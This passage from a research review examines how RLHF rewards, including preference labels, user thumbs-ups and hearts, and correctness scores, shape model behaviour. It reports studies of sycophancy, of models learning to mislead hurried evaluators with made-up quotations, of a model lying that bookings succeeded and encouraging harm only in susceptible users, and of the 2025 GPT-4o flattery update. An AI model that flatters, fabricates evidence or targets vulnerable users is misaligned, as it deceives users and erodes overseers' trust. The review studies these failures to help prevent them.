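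The swaps suggest that many preferences are weakly held and that people can make up reasons for them afterwards. They don't show that the choices were bad, because the swaps came after the choices. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, can miss this kind of instability. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no preference to learn, and the model tended to score longer answers higher.

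### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. If a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", an assistant's accuracy could fall by up to 27%. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback.

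"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference comparisons by the AI company Anthropic. The labels recorded how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model that used only these labels predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, other things being equal.

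Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human judges, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

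The test was demanding because the researchers used a reward model to select each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. Everyday sycophantic answers are probably less polished. The 95% figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement, since the bare corrections gave no explanation.

Reinforcement learning against this reward model made the policy more likely to repeat a user's mistake, for example by discussing a poem as the work of the wrong poet. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made this less common.

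#### When agreement is the right answer

Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgements matched people's on about 92% of the examples checked. The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' replies; and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

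| Collection | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the difference was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF may therefore be warranted. They tried to separate agreement from truthfulness but relied on GPT-4 to label both.

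The collections differed most on claims that called for correction. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or a personal conflict, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback favours flattery therefore depends on who does the judging and what the developers ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model rewarded for agreeing with many valid claims may learn to agree with claims in general, including invalid ones.

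#### How a small bias grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose a fraction p of the starting model's answers agree with it, and the weight of the KL penalty is b, as in the formula for the best possible policy. If the penalty is large enough to keep the change small, training changes p by about

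p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / b

With a reward gap of 0.1 and b = 0.5, training raises agreement by about 3 percentage points if 20% of the answers agree with the user at the start, but by only 0.2 points if 1% do. A model that rarely agrees with users therefore changes little, even with a biased reward. If the gap is negative, training makes agreement rarer.

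Corrections can have a higher average reward than agreement even when agreement wins most comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward minus the correction's reward equals the log-odds of the preference, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of people who choose the agreeing answer. Suppose a sycophantic answer wins 60% of the votes against each of nine weak corrections, for log-odds of +0.41 each, and 1% against one excellent correction, for −4.60. The average gap is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09, so the corrections have a slightly higher average reward. Stronger training would favour corrections more, because the best policy gives disproportionate weight to the answers with the highest rewards.

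Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's earlier answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with the reward models. The replies that agreed earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The overall effect therefore depends on the proportion of each kind of question, which may help explain the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues. In this experiment, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

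### Thirty-five readers with three minutes each

Training that rewards whatever persuades people could make them worse at spotting errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens. They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, had to choose an option and argue for it.

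The researchers first fine-tuned the model on human-written arguments, then trained it with PPO, separately for each of two reward models. The general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. In a third experiment, on programming, they rewarded a different model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The study's human evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, so this reward imitated human judgement.

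For the reading questions, 35 evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes for each judgement, and they earned $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if it was wrong. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

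| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the experiments. For the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 percentage points, equivalent to four or five questions in 250.

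Higher approval would be welcome if people had simply stopped rejecting right answers. The error rates show that this isn't what happened. Approving one more wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while approving one more right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness stays constant, then

increase in wrong answers approved = (increase in approval + increase in error rate) / 2

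Both sides are shares of all answers. With the general reward model, this gives an increase in approved wrong answers of about (9.4 + 7.4) / 2 = 8.4 points. Total approval rose by 9.4 points, so approved right answers increased by only about 1.0. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers increased by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8.

The error rate rose for 76% of the evaluators with the general reward model and 71% with the task-specific one, so a few gullible readers can't explain the result. The evaluators didn't become careless either, since they used nearly all of their three minutes both times.

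Before training, the model often defended wrong answers badly, for instance by arguing for one option and then the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and their flaws were harder to see. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more believable. In one answer about academic publishing, the trained version made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

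Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. But on the reading questions, this reward did not teach the models to explain their choices. Their arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

### A story the model could not read

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll planned to build on this experiment. When they reran the code for the reading questions, they noticed that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model had answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

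They traced the problem to the input. During training, the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096. GPT-4o judged that most of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the model's argument, without the story, so they could score how an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it.

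When a model can't know the answer and its judge can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right. The critics therefore consider the setup unrealistic and attribute the misleading behaviour largely to it. They also object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. A reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

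The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a policy that could read long texts, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from roughly 52% to 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

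This is good evidence that the original result is fragile, but it leaves several questions open.

- **One setting.** The critics did not retrain the model with the task-specific reward model. For programming, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they ran no corrected training. They would be somewhat surprised if this flaw explained most of the programming result.
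- **No human evaluators.** The corrected model was still wrong on 28% of the questions. Nobody has tested whether its wrong answers became more convincing.
- **No single cause.** When the critics put the missing-text problems back but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped substantially. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose. The new policy or the reasoning step may therefore have been enough to stop the reward hacking.

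The original researchers defend both choices. They point out that popular training software often shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, as some earlier studies had done. The critics answer that judges in those studies had other help checking an argument. The researchers now describe their setup as a model organism, meaning a simplified system built to study a problem, but maintain that the deception it produced was unintended.

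Their defence of withholding the source text is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. Hurried annotators often judge an answer without checking its source, and a reward model trained on their judgments may do the same. But developers who want correct answers would normally let the policy read the text it is asked about.

The human evaluation results still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Evaluators who could see the full passage accepted more wrong answers from the models after training than before. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can teach a model to bluff persuasively when the model lacks information and the reward can't detect this, but it doesn't show that RLHF usually does so.

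Missing text may not be the whole explanation either. The model improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly. The paper doesn't specify whether those runs used the same shortened stories. If they did, the model could have learned to answer more accurately from them but didn't with approval-based rewards.

Similar conditions can arise without a bug, for example when someone asks a chatbot about something absent from its training text and the annotator has no source to check the answer against.

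### Rewarding what readers decide

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared people's approval of explanations with whether the explanations helped them reach the right conclusion. Participants read short posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the posts came from Reddit before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 had written the rest from summaries of those posts. Alongside each post, participants saw a few hints from another model about what to look for, such as slang or neatly balanced phrases, but no verdict on who had written it.

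The researchers trained the open model Qwen 3.6 27B to write these hints, using GRPO with several different rewards:

- **Preferences.** They collected 18,891 choices between two explanations and trained a reward model on them, as in ordinary RLHF.
- **The model's own correctness.** The model wrote its hints and then its own verdict, and earned +1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong.
- **Readers' decisions.** They collected 21,263 decisions by people who had read a post with its hints. A small network learned to predict these decisions, and the reward was the logarithm of the predicted probability that a reader would decide correctly.

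They then tested the hints on new posts and new readers. The table shows how often readers were right, adjusted for differences between readers and between posts.

| What the hints were trained on | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| The model's own correctness | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
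| Nothing (untrained model) | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| No hints shown | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Preference training produced explanations that people preferred to those of untrained commercial models 62.2% of the time. But readers who used them were right only 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for readers without explanations. The explanations did not help with AI-written posts. They often drew attention to emotional or informal language, which made readers think a person had written the post.

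The preference data contained little that could have corrected this. In some pairs of explanations about an AI-written post, one pointed towards AI and the other towards a human author. People chose the one that pointed towards AI 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. They had a clearer preference for length, choosing the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when the two differed by more than 50 words.

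Rewarding the model's own correctness made it good at the task but did little better for readers. The model's verdicts were right 85.6% of the time, but people who read its hints were right only 54.7% of the time. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that rewarding correct answers produced unconvincing arguments. A correctness reward can make a model's answers more reliable without helping readers see why they are right.

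Training on decisions worked better because its reward depended on both the reader's response and the correct answer. An explanation that persuaded readers of a wrong answer earned a low reward, even if they liked it. This approach can't replace preference ratings for questions without known answers.

Only 97 people tested the preference-trained hints, compared with 325 for the decision-trained ones, and the conditions did not all run at the same time. The gap of almost ten points is probably too large for these differences to explain. But the hints followed a fixed format and gave no verdict, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbot answers. In a second test, readers guessed a US politician's party from a speech. Decision-trained hints raised their accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%, but Shu and colleagues did not try preference training on that task.

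The reward based on decisions also had errors that training could exploit. The network simulating readers predicted that people shown the decision-trained hints would be right 71.2% of the time, but they were right 63.7% of the time before statistical adjustment. Some of the apparent improvement in training therefore came from hints that worked on the simulated reader but not on real ones. The network did not overestimate readers' accuracy in any of the three other trained conditions the researchers checked.

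## What happens when the ratings come from ordinary users?

Paid annotators have to choose between two answers, whereas chatbot users see one answer in the middle of a task and almost always continue without rating it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. But these ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the system, so developers have good reason to want to train on them.

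Ratings of single answers are harder to learn from than choices between two answers. When an annotator compares two answers to the same question, the question can't explain the choice. A user's rating of a single answer depends on the topic and the user's mood as well as the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in public use, notes that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes an answer good.

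### Why more ratings may not help

Suppose 1,000 users see a wrong but pleasing answer to a question, and another 1,000 see a right but unwelcome one. Suppose also that more users are satisfied with the right answer, but they feel less urge to say so than those satisfied with the wrong one.

| | Wrong but pleasing | Right but unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 700 |
| Thumbs up | 5% of them = 30 | 1% of them = 7 |
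| Dissatisfied users | 400 | 300 |
| Thumbs down | 2.5% of them = 10 | 7% of them = 21 |
| Positive share of ratings | 75% | 25% |

If a thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0, the wrong answer receives an average reward of +0.020 and the right one −0.014. Ten times as many users would produce the same averages. If developers knew how often satisfied users click, they could correct the error by dividing each answer's thumbs-up count by that rate, which gives 30 / 0.05 = 600 satisfied users for the wrong answer and 7 / 0.01 = 700 for the right one. But they can't tell from the clicks how many of the silent users were satisfied.

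Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a false answer can satisfy them. This would remain a problem even if every user left a rating.

### When users can check the answer

User feedback has worked well when the user could see the evidence. *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) studied a system that answers a question by highlighting a phrase in a paragraph. The study simulated user feedback with existing datasets, giving the system a reward of 1 if it highlighted exactly the labelled phrase and −0.1 otherwise. The system started with only 64 labelled examples, then used a policy gradient to learn from feedback on its own answers.

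The table gives word-overlap scores (F1) on six datasets. The last column shows the score after ordinary training on the full set of labelled answers.

| Dataset | After 64 examples | After simulated feedback | Full labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 | 81.6 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 | 67.5 | 80.0 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 61.8 | 81.2 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 | 17.5 | 78.6 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 | 1.1 | 71.0 |
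| SearchQA | 34.4 | 3.1 | 83.8 |

TriviaQA and SearchQA match answers to web text automatically, so the simulated user often gave wrong verdicts, which probably caused the failures. When the system was first trained on 1,024 labelled examples instead of 64, feedback improved it on all six datasets. Where learning worked, randomly reversing 8% of the verdicts did little harm, but reversing 20% could make a weak system fail.

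Feedback also helped systems adapt to new datasets. A system trained on SearchQA improved from 45 to 84 on SQuAD without seeing any of SQuAD's labelled answers.

Real users are less consistent than a dataset, so tests with them matter more. In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (2023), Gao, Chen and colleagues deployed an extractive question-answering system to people who asked their own questions and judged the answers right, partly right or wrong. Over thousands of interactions, the system improved from one round of feedback to the next, and it could adapt to new subject areas. *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (2022) describes another deployed system, in which a second model learned from users' feedback to reorder candidate answers. Accuracy rose even on a set of Canadian questions for which the researchers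 had collected no feedback.

The highlighted passage probably explains these results. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still read the paragraph and check whether it supports the highlighted phrase. A short phrase copied from a document also leaves little room for flattery. But the passage itself may be false, as with GopherCite's quotations.

### When the user cannot see the outcome

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The models practised on simulated users by day and were fine-tuned each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. A separate model read the users' reactions and decided which ones counted as approval, without seeing whether the attempts had succeeded.

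In a simulated online shop, users reacted to what the model had actually bought, but their politeness still misled the reader, the system that scored their replies. One user who got nothing thanked the model warmly "for trying to help me", and the reader scored this as full approval. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, almost stopped buying anything, and never recovered. Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this reader, four of five runs performed close to a model trained on true outcomes for two weeks, although their performance declined later.

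The better reader did not help in a customer-service test, where customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. They sincerely thanked the agent for bookings it had not changed, so no reader could have detected those failures from their reactions. Of the conversations the reader accepted, 80% were failures, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Mistaken thanks can't explain the whole fall, because the success rate of a model trained only on real successes also fell, to 13%.

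### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested user feedback on a much larger scale. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would add a heart. They then used it, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter model. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

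In a live test, each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes several times to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

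Hearts are so rare that even large tests are imprecise. A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 1% to 19%.

The most important result for question answering is that the heart-predicting reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. But its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, so it may be more useful for predicting users' reactions to a new model than for training one.

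*CharacterFlywheel* reaches a similar conclusion about thumbs-up ratings. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the full answer that followed, so the reward model trained on these ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using such models as a direct reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking sampled answers.

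### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

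OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was more specific, explaining that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

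Adding a reward based on user ratings can tip the total in favor of flattering answers even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the original reward but 0.5 lower on user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the honest answer leads by 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, but at a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer leads by 0.1.

OpenAI did not publish its weights or a version of the model trained without the ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is therefore weaker evidence against thumbs ratings than people often assume. OpenAI still described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

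The failure of the checks before release is better documented. No test measured sycophancy. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The user test measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups was likely to do well on it.

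OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases and said it would change how it uses feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

### Misleading only the users who fall for it

A model can also learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that needs a good or bad label for each answer instead of ranked pairs of answers.

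In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users used the model as a therapist to discuss temptations such as drugs. At first, all of these users rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to provide it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others sound advice. Suppose the 2% give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for caution, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that cautions everyone gets an average reward of 0.98, while one that encourages only the 2% gets 1, so training favors telling the two groups apart.

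| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Cautions everyone | 0.98 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 1.00 |

The third strategy adds only 0.02 to the average reward, but it raises the reward from 0 to 1 in conversations with susceptible users. A model can learn this strategy during training if something in the conversation identifies those users. Here, the user's background implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result did not require that cue.

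Ordinary users can be easier to exploit than annotators because their messages and saved history give a model much more information about them. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, such as the persuasive arguments in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

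The researchers used only simulated users and instructed them to reward bad behaviour. They concede that one of their four settings, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

### Corrections in the user's own words

Users often say what is wrong with an answer without clicking anything. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found explicit feedback in up to about 30% of chats in a standard collection. Training on feedback extracted from such conversations improved models.

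In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), the same researchers planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without a user comment and 95.6% with a simulated one. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. With comments from real conversations, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These last figures are less certain because the AI model used to judge whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human checkers on those conversations.

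In the planted-error cases where Gemini 3 Flash succeeded only with the comment, a stronger model acting as judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. Developers who use an AI judge to decide which user feedback to train on may therefore discard useful corrections. However, the study only tested revision and did not train models on the comments.

Some comments express one user's preference and should not change the model for everyone. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement rather than correcting an error. The researchers' filter classified only 47.9% of the real comments as applying to all users who might ask the same question.

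Users can also be wrong, so a model has to accept good corrections and resist bad ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model abandons a right answer under pressure, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. It also tests whether models echo a user's opinions and whether they excuse users whom other people judged to be in the wrong. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so no single number can measure how sycophantic current models are.

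A friendlier tone may itself cause problems. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy also still occurs in real conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. The analysis covered only people who had been harmed, so it can't show how common such messages are among users in general.

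## How should a reward treat a wrong guess and an "I don't know"?

A binary correctness reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model guesses with probability p of being right, its average reward is p, so guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always answers, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. If it answers only the questions it knows, it gets 60 right and none wrong. The first strategy still scores about four points higher under the 0/1 reward.

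### What a wrong answer should cost

The usual correction is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The average reward for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call this threshold t. A developer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t should therefore set L = t / (1 − t). The last two columns show the total scores of the two strategies in the example.

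| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Always answers | Answers only what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −44 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −260 | 60 |

Developers can create the same incentive without negative numbers by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The two versions are identical under GRPO, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

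The formula doesn't determine the right value of t, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. That harm varies from one question to the next.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also use test scores to choose between models and training methods, and most tests score answers only as right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this helps explain why hallucinations persist.

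Their argument starts with the first stage of training. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

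Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but abstaining loses points on most tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on that test, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

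Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. These are their results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of less than 8%, so o4-mini is better only for people who want almost any guess.

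Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The rule might be that "I don't know" earns 75% credit, or that only right answers count and the model should make its best guess. With the second rule, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from abstaining.

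They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows scores without and with this check. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
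| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. When the question included an instruction to guess, accuracy rose slightly with the check (from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro). But in that condition the check was used differently, to pick the better of the two answers.

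Even with the rule stated, the models answered too often. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate their chances of being right more accurately.

The proposal has other weaknesses, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers, so a model could follow stated rules perfectly and still present guesses as fact in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1987". The experiment shows how tests rank models, but it doesn't show how developers respond to the rankings. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so developers must weigh more than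 accuracy.

### A reward with three values

Developers can also penalize errors directly during training. In *TruthRL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. They compared these models with others trained on a binary reward, which gave −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers.

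Suppose a model gives four answers to a question: one right, one "I don't know" and two wrong. The three-valued rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The abstention's advantage is (0 + 0.25) / 0.83 = +0.30, so training makes it more likely. The right answer gets +1.51 and each wrong answer −0.90. Under the binary reward, the abstention and the wrong answers each get −0.58.

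The result depends on the other answers in the group:

| Answers in the group | Advantage of "I don't know", three values | Advantage of "I don't know", binary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 "I don't know" | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 1 right, 1 "I don't know", 2 wrong | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| 1 "I don't know", 3 wrong | +1.73 | 0 |

The three-valued reward discourages the model from abstaining on questions it usually gets right and encourages it to abstain on those it usually gets wrong, while the binary reward never encourages abstaining.

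The researchers trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other collections. They told every model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives averages over the four tests for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents. "IDK" is the share of questions left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right, with documents | Wrong | IDK | Right, without documents | Wrong | IDK |
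|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

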